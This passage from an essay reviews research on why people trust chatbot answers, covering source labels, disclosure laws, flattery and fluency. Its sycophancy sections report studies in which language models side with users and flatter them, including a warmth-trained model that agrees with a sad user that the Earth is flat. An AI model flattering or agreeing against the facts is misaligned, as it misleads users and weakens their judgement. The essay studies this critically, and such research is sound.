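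If Mark Pollard followed this rule, he believed ChatGPT about his visa because he took the chatbot for something like a database of entry requirements. In that case, emoji and small talk might have made the answer less convincing by reminding him of people, who guess and misremember.

The Media Equation and the machine heuristic can both apply to the same user, but they lead to different predictions when a researcher changes the stated author of an answer from a person to a machine. If Reeves and Nass are right, the change should make little difference, because people respond to social cues whatever they know about the source. If people use the machine heuristic, they should find a factual answer more credible when they are told a machine wrote it.

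### When people prefer algorithms and when they avoid them

Research on simpler algorithms found both a preference for machines and a dislike of them. In 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". When people estimated, for example, a stranger's weight from a photograph, they moved their estimates further towards advice they thought came from an algorithm than towards advice they thought came from other people. In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey had reported "algorithm aversion". People who had watched a statistical model make forecasts, including some errors, were less willing to bet on it than people who had not, even though the model forecast better than humans did.

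These findings are compatible because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, and professional forecasters gave it less weight than lay people did.

Customers' responses to algorithms also depend on the task. Gelbrich and colleagues found that these responses were more favorable, relative to those for human staff, when the task was practical, and less favorable when the role required high qualifications. A follow-up meta-analysis, *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues, 2026), compared tasks by what could go wrong. Customers saw automated agents as slightly less competent than humans when the main risk was a poor result, as with financial advice. The gap disappeared for tasks that might hurt a customer's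 self-esteem, such as private tutoring, perhaps because a machine does not judge anyone. It was largest when bystanders were watching.

Someone who is alone and asks a chatbot a factual question, such as one about a visa, is therefore in a situation where people tend to favour a machine's advice. But most regular users have also seen chatbots make mistakes, which should make them averse to that advice. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, the assistant repeatedly misled some students, and aversion seems to have affected those students' ratings of its advice more than their answers.

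### The same advice from a doctor, a nurse or an AI

Researchers can test the machine heuristic by keeping a text fixed and changing only its stated author. *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* (Reis, Reis and Kunde, 2024) reports two experiments that did this with 2,280 people. Participants read four exchanges in which a patient asked about topics such as giving up smoking or having a colonoscopy. The researchers attributed the replies to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor working with an AI. ChatGPT had actually drafted all the replies, and a doctor had edited them.

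People rated the replies as less reliable when they thought an AI had written them, by 0.28 standard deviations in the first experiment. In the second, they were also less willing to follow the advice. They rated replies attributed to a doctor working with an AI no higher than those attributed to an AI alone. This is a problem for the machine heuristic, because if people assume machines are objective, adding one to a qualified doctor should make the advice seem more reliable.

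The participants were judging advice to someone else, and their behaviour showed no such bias. At the end of the second experiment, they could save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the replies. Similar shares did so whether the service used doctors (about 19%) or an AI (18%). But saving a link shows curiosity rather than belief, so they might not have followed the AI's advice.

A newer study, *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice* (Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg, 2026), found a similar result. It told 1,502 Americans that health advice came from a human nurse, ChatGPT, or an "AI nurse" trained on medical data. On a five-point scale, the advice averaged 3.5 for credibility when attributed to the human nurse and between 3.1 and 3.2 when attributed to either AI. Participants also did not see the AIs as less politically biased than the nurse, although the machine heuristic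 should lead people to expect machines to be unbiased.

The comparison between the two AIs tests another prediction of the Media Equation. In the 1990s, Reeves and Nass found that viewers preferred news on a television labelled as a news specialist. If the same holds for chatbots, people should find medical advice more credible from a specialist chatbot than from a general one. Landrum and colleagues found no significant difference, though ChatGPT was rated slightly more credible. Participants knew ChatGPT's name and had never heard of the AI nurse, which may have cancelled out an advantage for the specialist.

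The content of the advice mattered about as much as its source. Landrum and colleagues also varied whether the advice matched common expectations, though both versions were accurate. The intuitive version recommended cutting saturated fat to lower cholesterol, while the counterintuitive one said full-fat dairy was fine if one ate fewer carbohydrates. Participants rated the intuitive advice about 0.3 points more credible regardless of its source, and the difference was larger when the patient had chest pain. If people judge wrong answers in the same way, they will tend to believe a chatbot's errors when these sound like common sense.

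Some people may still use a version of the machine heuristic. Participants who were more sceptical of conventional medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent (*r* = .18). But they did not rate ChatGPT higher, so the correlation may have more to do with how the AI nurse was described than with machines in general.

### Political messages and faulty arguments

Credibility ratings may not show whether a message changes anyone's mind. To measure this directly, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, asked 1,601 Americans how much they supported a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, before and after reading a message in favour of it. GPT-4o wrote all the messages. The researchers attributed them to an expert AI model or a human policy expert, or gave no author.

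The messages raised support by about 10 points on a 100-point scale. They were about 1 point less persuasive when labeled as written by AI than when labeled as written by a human, a nonsignificant difference, and people judged them about equally accurate. But the 95% confidence interval includes a loss of almost 3 points, nearly a third of the average effect. Among participants who believed the label, the estimated loss was 1.8 points (*p* = .063). The AI label may therefore still make messages moderately less persuasive. It made practically no difference compared with no label, but 31% of readers who saw no label guessed that an AI wrote the message.

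The topics may explain why the label mattered less here than in medicine. Gallegos and colleagues deliberately chose policies on which few people had firm views, and the messages relied on evidence and expert endorsements, which readers can weigh without thinking much about the author. A patient cannot easily check medical advice, so they have more reason to care who gave it.

A label might also distract people from the quality of an argument. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested this with comments that did or did not contain logical fallacies. People trusted comments labelled as human (3.7) much more than those labelled as AI (2.9) or not labelled (2.7). When comments had no label, people were slightly less confident about fallacious ones than about sound ones, but this difference was not significant when comments had a label. However, the effect of fallacies on confidence did not differ reliably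 across the labelling conditions, so this is only weak evidence that labels make people less critical.

### Conversations with an AI presented as a person

All these participants read finished texts. Two experiments tested whether the stated source matters in a live conversation, by having an LLM argue people out of their beliefs.

Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, asked 955 people to describe a conspiracy theory or other poorly supported belief they held, which GPT-4o then argued against. The researchers introduced GPT-4o to some people as an AI and to others as an "expert", and varied whether its tone was neutral or humanlike. People's confidence in their conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points out of 100, and neither the introduction nor the tone made a significant difference.

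The word "expert" only implied a human. In their comments afterwards, 45% of that group clearly described a human partner and 21% suspected an AI, while the rest wrote too little to tell. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result, but the experiment is still a weaker test than one in which everyone in the group thought they were talking to a person.

Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, used a stronger deception. They recruited people with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine and had them debate a conspiracy theory about the disease with Anthropic's Claude. Some participants knew it was an AI. The researchers told the others they were talking to a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, and made this believable with delays, occasional spelling mistakes and sessions held only during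 office hours.

Ballot and colleagues found that confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by 7 points with the AI label and by 13 with the human one. They had expected the AI label to work better, partly because they thought people would see a machine as neutral. Instead, people saw the AI as less neutral than the supposed human, and as more of a threat to their freedom to make up their own minds.

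The comparison is not entirely fair, because the researchers excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, and those who remained may have been easier to persuade in general. This probably doesn't explain the whole difference. About 180 people remained in the human-label group, so if the 87 had been included and none had changed their beliefs, the average fall would have been just under 9 points, still slightly more than with the AI label. But a gap that small could easily be due to chance, so the true effect of the label may be much smaller than 6 points.

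Claude also wrote in a humanlike way under both labels, which may have seemed odd to people who knew it was an AI. But Boissin and colleagues varied tone and label separately and found no sign of this problem.

The two experiments may have produced different results because people care more about the source when their health is at stake. Ballot and colleagues also suggest that people have become warier of AI after disappointing experiences and bad publicity. They doubt that the machine heuristic applies to LLMs, since researchers established it with systems that recommended news. They say people may have developed a different rule of thumb for chatbots, which converse and make things up. Within their AI-label group, people who thought more highly of machines did change their minds more (*r* = .33). But they gave these opinions after the debate, so people whom an AI had failed to persuade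 may have rated machines lower for that reason.

### What it means when a label has no effect

Knowing that an answer comes from a machine can change how people respond to it, contrary to the Media Equation's prediction. The AI label lowered credibility in the medical experiments and probably reduced persuasion in the debates about COVID-19. These effects were mostly small, and Gallegos's and Boissin's teams found no effect from the label. In the 162 studies that Zhou and colleagues reviewed, people relied on artificial agents about as much, on average, as on equally good humans.

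Not every such null result supports the Media Equation, because a label will also make no difference if people ignore the source and judge only the text. For example, a reader can accept a good argument for paying student athletes without responding socially to anyone. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers also have to change the social cues while keeping the content fixed.

| Explanation | Stated author changes from human to AI | Answer gains humanlike cues |
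|---|---|---|
| People respond socially | Little or no change in belief | Belief rises or falls, depending on the kind of person the cues suggest |
| People judge only the content | No change | No change |
| People use the machine heuristic | Belief in factual answers rises | Belief in factual answers falls |

Boissin and colleagues varied both and found that neither had an effect, which fits the second row. They conclude that the LLM persuaded people with facts and evidence. But their result does not rule out the Media Equation, because even the neutral version conversed fluently.

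Style did matter in an experiment on financial advice. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) gave 285 people advice in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner or an online forum. The facts, figures and reasoning were the same, and the source label varied separately from the style. People preferred the planner's style to the AI's on nine of ten measures. Without any label, they preferred it on eight, by up to 0.6 standard deviations. This is hard to explain if people judge only the content. It fits the Media Equation's prediction that people find an answer more credible when it sounds like it came from the right sort of person, though a planner's style may also simply be easier to follow.

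An AI label might also make an answer seem both more objective and less caring, and these opposite effects could cancel out in the average. The label made the most difference for advice written in the AI's style, so labels may matter more for some texts than for others.

Most of these experiments do not show whether an AI label would help people reject bad advice, which limits their use as evidence about overtrust. The medical advice was accurate, Gallegos and colleagues corrected factual errors in their messages, and the LLMs in the debates argued against false beliefs. When an AI label lowers belief in accurate advice, people are trusting that advice too little.

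### Preferring an AI's advice without following it

People who talk to an AI adviser may like it better than the label experiments suggest. This happened in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the experiment in which advice did not change people's donations. Participants could win £97 and said how they would split it with a malaria charity. Before deciding, some discussed the choice with ChatGPT and others with another participant. The researchers told everyone truthfully whether their adviser was an AI or a person. On a seven-point scale, people rated the AI's trustworthiness 5.6 and the human's 4.4.

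People may have preferred the AI just because its advice was more thorough, so their preference does not show that they trusted it because it was a machine. ChatGPT wrote an average of 525 words per conversation, compared with 65 for the human advisers, and it was much more likely to give facts about the charity and reasons for its suggestions. The human advisers were ordinary participants with no special knowledge.

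People donated an average of £26 after talking to ChatGPT, £28 after talking to a person and £30 with no adviser, but the differences were not significant. When advisers suggested an amount, however, the AI and the humans both suggested about £36, so the two groups had little reason to decide differently. The decision also had no right answer, so people may split a prize according to their own values and still believe everything a chatbot tells them about factual matters such as visas.

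Gelbrich and colleagues found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour across 327 experiments. Customers responded slightly more negatively to automated agents than to human ones overall (*r* = −.13), but the researchers detected no difference in behaviour, such as what people chose or bought. Only eight of the results for chatbots concerned behaviour, and the studies ended in June 2023, so they provide little evidence about how people behave with today's LLMs.

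In the same meta-analysis, chatbots did better relative to human staff if they had a name and worse if they looked more humanlike. It is hard to explain both results with a simple rule about human cues. If such cues always helped, the humanlike look should have helped too, and if they always weakened the machine heuristic, the name should have hurt.

### Intelligence or the capacity to feel

A chatbot can seem to have some human qualities but not others. Psychologists distinguish the capacity to think, remember and plan from the capacity to feel emotions and sensations. In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) tested which of these perceived capacities is associated with taking an LLM's advice.

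In the study, 410 Americans answered 40 questions, such as whether Colombia or Germany has more people. After each answer, participants saw what they thought was ChatGPT's choice and could change their own. The choices they saw actually came from people who had done the task earlier. Participants also rated how capable they thought ChatGPT was of 20 mental states, including reasoning, memory, happiness and fear, and whether it was conscious.

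People took ChatGPT's advice more often if they thought it more intelligent, and slightly less often if they thought it more able to feel. Stated trust can be misleading. People who thought ChatGPT more conscious said they trusted its advice more in general (*r* = .25), but they were, if anything, less likely to follow it (*r* = −.10). Frequent users of companion apps such as Replika were also more likely to think ChatGPT conscious and less likely to take its advice.

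These are correlations, and they may depend on the task. A capacity for emotion doesn't help with comparing populations, but it might seem relevant to advice about a divorce. Still, the correlations are evidence against the idea that people accept factual answers because they sense a being with feelings behind them. Reeves and Nass did not make that claim, but their account does not explain why intelligence matters so much more than feeling. The machine heuristic explains this a little better, because people expect memory and reasoning from computers, but they also look for both in a human expert.

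In the same experiment, ChatGPT's advice was right 62.5% of the time, almost exactly as often as the participants' first answers. When the two conflicted, participants switched to ChatGPT's answer 58% of the time. They were giving it slightly more weight than their own, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Many probably expected ChatGPT to be more accurate about populations than it appeared to be here, which would have been a reasonable guess about the real ChatGPT.

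Miederer and colleagues also found that how competent an agent seems does not depend much on how human it seems. Customers saw automated agents as far less humanlike than people but only slightly less competent (the differences, expressed as correlations, were 0.60 and 0.13). A statistical model in which the two impressions arise side by side fitted the data better than one in which seeming human makes an agent seem competent. The researchers had few studies that measured both impressions, and such a model cannot establish cause, but the result is consistent with what Kadambi and colleagues found when they varied a chatbot's competence.

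### What disclosure can achieve

People do respond to information that gives them a reason to doubt a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT correct 2,144 Americans' misconceptions about economics, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some people first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the political party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning made them argue back more and reduced ChatGPT's effect on their beliefs by 28%, which left most of the effect in place. A vaguer notice about bias, which took no side and added that AI companies try to correct it, reduced the effect significantly less. Because ChatGPT was defending the consensus among economists, the warning made people less willing to accept good information.

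Disclosure laws mostly require a much simpler message. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI unless it is obvious, a duty the Act set to begin in August 2026. California's companion chatbot law, in force since January 2026, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and reminders at least every three hours for users known to be minors. These rules should help most where people would otherwise be deceived, as the participants in the COVID-19 debates were. They should do little for someone like Pollard, who knew he was using ChatGPT. Labels on published content can have larger effects. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in the claims the images implied by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations, probably because such a label suggests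 that the pictured event never happened. A label on text does not show whether the text is true, and *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* found that people doubted even accurate headlines when they were labelled. Disclosure may therefore make people more doubtful of AI in general without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

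## Does a chatbot that flatters and agrees get believed more?

People tend to warm to those who praise them, even when the praise is insincere. In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) tested whether a computer's flattery has the same effect. They had 41 people work on a task with a computer that gave each of them either praise that seemed sincere, praise they knew was unrelated to their performance, or generic feedback.

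Compared with people given generic feedback, those given the arbitrary praise felt better, thought more highly of the computer and believed they had done better at the task. They responded much like those whose praise seemed sincere. Nass's later book, *The Man Who Lied to His Laptop*, adds that people liked the flattering computer as much as an accurate one.

The result most relevant to overtrust is how people rated their own performance. They seem to have accepted the computer's praise, although they knew it had no basis. Politeness can't easily explain this, since they were rating themselves and not the computer. But the praise had also put them in a better mood, which may have made all their ratings more generous. People also want praise to be true. Mark Pollard may likewise have wanted to believe ChatGPT's answer about Chile, because it spared him a visa application.

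The experiment had about 14 people in each group, so it could reliably detect only differences of about a standard deviation or more. It therefore doesn't establish that sincere and arbitrary praise work equally well. Fogg and Nass also had no group praised by a person, so they had to compare their results with earlier research on human flattery.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

The flattery in the 1997 study did not depend on what people did. A chatbot can also agree with a particular opinion or defend a particular action. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 11 LLMs do this. Across 3,027 requests for personal advice, the models endorsed users' past or planned actions 48% more often than human advisers did.

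The researchers also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in a dispute. Forum users had blamed every poster, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases on average. In an example that The Decoder quotes, someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The top human reply was that visitors are supposed to take their rubbish with them, while GPT-4o called the poster's "intention to clean up after yourselves" commendable.

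For the advice requests, these percentages cover only replies that explicitly endorsed or rejected the user's action, which were fewer than a third of the typical model's replies. But the 2025 preprint of the paper reports that when the researchers counted the remaining replies in different ways, models still endorsed users' actions much more often than people did. In the Reddit test, a model could disagree with the forum only by siding with the post's author, so a model that misjudged disputes at random would also have looked sycophantic.

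### Advice about quarrels

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how such replies affect users. In two of them, people imagined they had written a Reddit post and read a reply that either approved of what they had done or blamed them. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with GPT-4o for eight rounds. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

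| | Imagined conflict, style varied | Imagined conflict, source varied | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.0 | +1.5 | +1.0 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |

The table shows the difference, in points on seven-point scales, between people who received approval and people who received blame. People also trusted the approving chatbot more, though these differences were smaller. In the real conflicts, they trusted its ability 8% more and its integrity 9% more, and they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again.

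The experiments had no comparison group that used a neutral chatbot or no chatbot, so they can't show whether approval made people surer they were right or blame made them less sure. The researchers had tried neutral replies, but people often read them as approval. The averages suggest that much of the difference came from blame. People who received approval rated themselves about 5.3 out of 7 for being right in the first experiment and about 5.2 in the third. Those who received blame rated themselves about 3.3 in an imagined conflict but 4.2 in a real one. The conflicts differed, so this comparison is rough, but people seem to have resisted blame more when the conflict was their own.

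The experiments show that a chatbot's opinion about a quarrel can change how people judge themselves. This is close to overtrust when most people would reject that opinion, though a quarrel has no answer that one can look up. The experiments don't show whether people accept more false statements about visas or medicines from a chatbot that agrees with them.

### Praise without agreement, and agreement without praise

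A sycophantic reply usually both praises the user and agrees with them. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied the two separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a version of GPT-4o that began with a balanced overview and then asked for the user's opinion. The chatbot then either took the user's side or kept presenting both sides, either with compliments or in a neutral tone.

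In Sun and Wang's study, a chatbot that both complimented people and agreed with them seemed less authentic, as measured by asking whether it seemed artificial, insincere or eager to please. Compliments did increase social presence, from 3.6 to 4.1 on a seven-point scale, and agreement made people less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. If people respond to chatbots as they do to other people, one might expect the combination to help most, since people like those who praise them and those who share their views.

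| Perceived authenticity (1 to 7) | Took the user's side | Presented both sides |
|---|---|---|
| With compliments | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral tone | 4.09 | 3.71 |

One participant compared the agreeable, complimentary chatbot to a "yes man", and 26 people expressed similar doubts. Agreement from the neutral version could seem like a considered judgement. One participant thought it had agreed because "I was making good points", but Sun and Wang had instructed it to agree with everyone.

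This doesn't match the simple social prediction, but it may still fit the Media Equation. People distrust human yes-men too, so someone who distrusts a fawning chatbot may be applying an ordinary social rule. As with the computer teammate in Johnson and Gardner's experiment, the theory can explain either outcome unless its supporters say in advance how much flattery is too much. They could perhaps set that limit by testing the same replies with a human speaker.

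Sun and Wang's result is harder to reconcile with the flattery experiment, in which people responded well to praise that they knew was arbitrary. The results may differ because the computer in 1997 praised people's work without taking a position on anything. People may also have learned to recognise chatbot flattery since then. Or they may like a flatterer even while finding it insincere.

The evidence on trust is weaker than the evidence on authenticity. Sun and Wang infer the effect on trust from a mediation analysis that assumes authenticity leads to trust, but participants may have trusted the chatbot first and then judged it authentic. The interaction between praise and agreement was only moderately significant (*p* = .033), and participants barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary version 5.0 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.8.

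The conversations also didn't change people's opinions of driverless cars on average. Among people who started with a clear opinion, 73% kept or strengthened it after talking to the neutral chatbot that agreed with them, compared with 57% after talking to the neutral one that presented both sides. With about 56 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance.

### What people go on to choose

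Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, measured what people chose, usually with real money at stake. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how much to invest in stocks, how much to share with a stranger or how much tax someone owes. People said which way they were leaning, then either decided straight away or talked to a chatbot for about three minutes before deciding. One version behaved like an ordinary chatbot, and the other had an extra instruction to help people feel confident in their leaning.

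Even the ordinary version tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks, and 62% of the considerations it raised supported what the user was already inclined to do. If people took this at face value, those leaning towards a high number should have gone higher and those leaning towards a low one lower.

Talking with the ordinary chatbot shrank the gap between the two sides by about a fifth. Without a chatbot, their average choices were about 1.03 standard deviations apart. After the conversation, people leaning high chose 0.11 standard deviations lower than they otherwise would have, and people leaning low chose 0.10 higher. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the gap to grow.

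The most likely explanation is that the other 38% of the considerations mattered more. Someone leaning towards a risky investment has probably already thought of the possible gains, and may learn more from one mention of the risk than from three extra reasons to invest. In tasks with a correct answer, people also made somewhat smaller errors (by 0.12 standard deviations) after talking to the ordinary chatbot.

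Sycophancy still affected people, however. The version with the extra instruction raised supporting considerations 77% of the time, and the gap barely narrowed. This version also reduced errors by less than the ordinary one, though the difference was not always significant, but it made people more certain of their choices. One would expect overtrust to make people more certain without making them more accurate, and trust ratings alone would not have revealed this pattern.

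Conlon and Schwardmann found no sign that people want more flattery than chatbots already give them. Users rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic chatbot, but they compared it with a chatbot that told people they were in the wrong. Both results make sense if people like some agreement but not too much.

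The two studies also differ in what was at stake for users. A quarrel with a sister might threaten someone's self-image in a way that a decision about savings doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when identity or pride is involved. But their ordinary chatbot was fairly typical. When they sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies, every model gave more support than opposition, and they found no significant trend since 2024.

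### Warm models also make more mistakes

In all these experiments, the researchers controlled how much the chatbot agreed. In ordinary use, friendliness and agreement may occur together because of how developers train a model. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style without changing their meaning. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with known answers.

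| Questions about | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 8.6 points |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 points |
| Conspiracy theories and disinformation | 5.4 points |
| Trivia | 4.9 points |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised the chance of a wrong answer by 7.4 percentage points on average, well below the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. When the user stated a false belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. The gap also widened, to about 12 points, when the user expressed sadness. In the paper's illustration, a user who is feeling down suggests that the Earth is flat, and the warm model offers sympathy and agrees.

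Any retraining can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether warmth was responsible. They retrained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, and these did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from the smallest model on one test. They refused harmful requests about as often, too. The warm models' answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

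These checks are good evidence that warmth training caused the errors, though the warm and cold replies may have differed in other ways. The researchers compared only 50 rewritten messages with the originals, so they may have missed subtle changes in content. Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The published title's "can reduce accuracy" is better than the more definite wording of the earlier version, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), because developers may find ways to train a model to be both warm and accurate.

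No users took part in this research, so it does not show that people believe warm models more. It matters for overtrust because it makes records of ordinary use very hard to interpret. Suppose that, from either chatbot, users accept 80% of wrong answers that repeat what they already thought and 30% of other wrong answers. A neutral chatbot gives 20 wrong answers in every 100, of which 4 repeat the user's belief, so users accept 8 of the 20, or 40%. A warm chatbot gives 27 wrong answers in every 100, of which 10 repeat the user's belief, so users accept about 13 of the 27, or 49%.

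In this example, the warm chatbot made more mistakes, and more of them were hard for users to notice. Anyone comparing the two chatbots' records would therefore conclude that warmth had made people more credulous, even though no user became more likely to accept any given answer. Comparing records could also hide a real effect of style, because users who catch a warm chatbot in more errors may become more suspicious of it. Yazan and colleagues avoided both problems by holding the answers fixed.

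### Liking the flatterer or hearing one's own view

People may believe a sycophantic chatbot because they like being flattered, which is a social response. They may also believe it just because it repeats what they already think, as they might agree with a newspaper column that expresses their own views.

The flattery experiment is evidence that people like a computer that praises them. It can't show that liking a computer makes people believe it, because the only claim they accepted was the praise, which they had their own reasons to welcome.

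Cheng and colleagues' experiments are more informative, because they varied style and source separately from approval. A warm, informal style had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or on their willingness to make amends. Telling people that a human had written the reply raised their trust in the writer's integrity by 1.1 points and in the writer's ability by 0.6. But approval had about the same effect on their judgements whether it seemed to come from a human or an AI. If people were persuaded because they liked or trusted the adviser, approval from the more trusted adviser should have persuaded them more. A difference of up to about half a point could have gone undetected, so liking may still play a small part.

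People who thought the adviser objective were more affected by its approval. This fits the machine heuristic better than the idea that people believe flatterers because they like them, but people may also call an adviser objective because it has just agreed with them.

Conlon and Schwardmann similarly found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices best and flattery predicted them least. However, they did not vary flattery on its own, and their extra instruction increased agreement and supporting arguments along with flattery. In Sun and Wang's experiment, agreement seemed most authentic without compliments, which suggests that agreement doesn't need flattery to be convincing.

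On balance, the evidence favours agreement over liking as the reason people believe such a chatbot more. But agreement is itself a social cue. People like those who share their opinions, so they might believe even a plain reply that agrees with them partly because they like the chatbot. None of these experiments fully separates the two explanations.

A better experiment would first ask people factual questions and record their answers. The chatbot would then give each person a wrong answer that either matched or contradicted their own. It would also either praise something unrelated, such as how clearly the person writes, or offer no praise. Other participants would read the same wrong answers on a reference page. If people believe a chatbot more because they like it, unrelated praise should make them more likely to accept even an answer that contradicts their own. If they accept whatever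 they already think, praise should make no difference, and agreement with their own answer should increase acceptance as much on the page as in the chat.

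## What happens when fluent language has no speaker behind it?

A chatbot can be convincing without flattering anyone, because its answers read as if someone who knew the subject had written them. When the speaker is a person, fluency, detail and confidence are good reasons to believe an answer, because they are evidence of knowledge. Someone who has worked in a consulate can explain Chile's visa rules easily, including the exceptions and the names of the forms, while someone who hasn't will usually hesitate, stay vague or suggest asking somebody else.

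### How listeners guard against bad information

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that people have mental mechanisms, which it calls epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation. Listeners judge whether a speaker is competent (has the information) and benevolent (wants to share it honestly), and they compare what they hear with what they already believe. The paper likens this to walking down a crowded street, where people trust strangers not to bump into them but still pay them some attention.

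This challenges Dan Gilbert's view that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it. In one of his experiments, people read sentences about the meaning of Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When something distracted them from the signal, they tended to remember false sentences as true. Sperber and colleagues reply that nobody had any reason to care what a Monishna was. They cite a similar experiment from 2005 that used sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

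The rule about Chile mattered a lot to Mark Pollard, so on this view he should have been vigilant when he asked ChatGPT about it. But vigilance may work poorly on chatbots. Sperber and colleagues think the main danger in human communication is deception, and ChatGPT has no obvious motive to lie about visas. People still have to judge whether it is competent, and they judge competence partly by how a speaker talks.

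Checking the content does not help much either. According to Sperber and colleagues, listeners compare a statement only with the few background beliefs that come to mind as they interpret it. For example, most travellers know nothing that would contradict an invented visa rule. A system trained to predict text also tends to make plausible mistakes, which are the hardest to catch this way.

### What a confident mistake costs

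Fluency and confidence would be weaker evidence if people could bluff without consequences. The psychologist Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues tested those consequences in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007). Jarrett (2007) explains in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* that 48 students each read one of four versions of a court transcript. They considered a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted doubt. But when the witness turned out to be wrong about when a thief left a room, they considered the confident witness less credible than the doubtful one. This would be weak evidence on its own, with only about a dozen students per version, but a further experiment with 103 people had the same result.

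MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney conclude that people treat confidence as a sign of accuracy until they learn how well the two match in a particular speaker. Judging this match seems to be a fairly advanced skill, since in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, adults discredited speakers whose confidence didn't match their accuracy, but five- and six-year-olds did not.

People can avoid the penalty if they show confidence only in their manner. In *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019) asked 444 people to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task with a cash prize. Some participants read the candidates' statements, in which the confident one claimed to have beaten the vast majority of people in a practice round. Others watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds, but the confident one sprawled across the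 chairs and spoke in a confident voice.

At first, just over two-thirds of both groups chose the confident candidate. After learning that both candidates had scored below average, 60% of those who had read the boast chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

A chatbot also conveys confidence mostly through its manner, giving detailed answers without hedging but seldom claiming to be certain. But the candidate in the video made no claim that could turn out to be false. When Tenney and colleagues clearly tied confident behaviour to a claim that could turn out to be false, people penalised it. A chatbot that wrongly tells someone they don't need a visa has made such a claim, so people should trust it less once they discover the mistake. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment showed less trust in their ratings, but mostly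 not in their answers.

The threat of this penalty also makes people more careful before they speak. Someone who fears looking foolish will hedge or keep quiet. An LLM risks no embarrassment in a conversation. Its developer can lose customers over bad answers and retrain the model, but this happens slowly and targets average quality across millions of answers, so it does little to prevent any particular mistake.

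### When fluency stops being evidence

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much fluency should count. Suppose that half the people one might ask know a subject. Those who know it speak fluently about it 90% of the time, and those who don't manage to do so 30% of the time. These numbers are invented, but they give the chance that a fluent speaker knows the subject:

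(0.9 × 0.5) ÷ (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.75

Fluency has raised an even chance to 75%. Hesitation is informative too, since only 12.5% of hesitant speakers know the subject.

The result depends on how much more often the informed speak fluently than the uninformed, which here is three times as often. Now suppose that an LLM writes fluently 99% of the time, whether or not it has learned the right answer:

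(0.99 × 0.5) ÷ (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.5) = 0.5

The chance stays at 50%. A reader who judges the LLM as they would a person will be 75% sure when they should be 50% sure, and will almost never see the hesitation that would warn them.

Detail and confidence make this mistake worse. If fluency, detail and confidence were each three times as common among informed people as among uninformed people, and independent of one another, together they would raise a 50% chance that a person is informed to about 96%. In practice the cues overlap, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. But if an LLM displays them equally often with right and wrong answers, they don't change a 50% chance that its answer is right.

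Starting from an even chance is just a convenience. Someone who knows that a chatbot gets 95% of such questions right should start from 95% and not adjust that figure for how well a particular answer is written.

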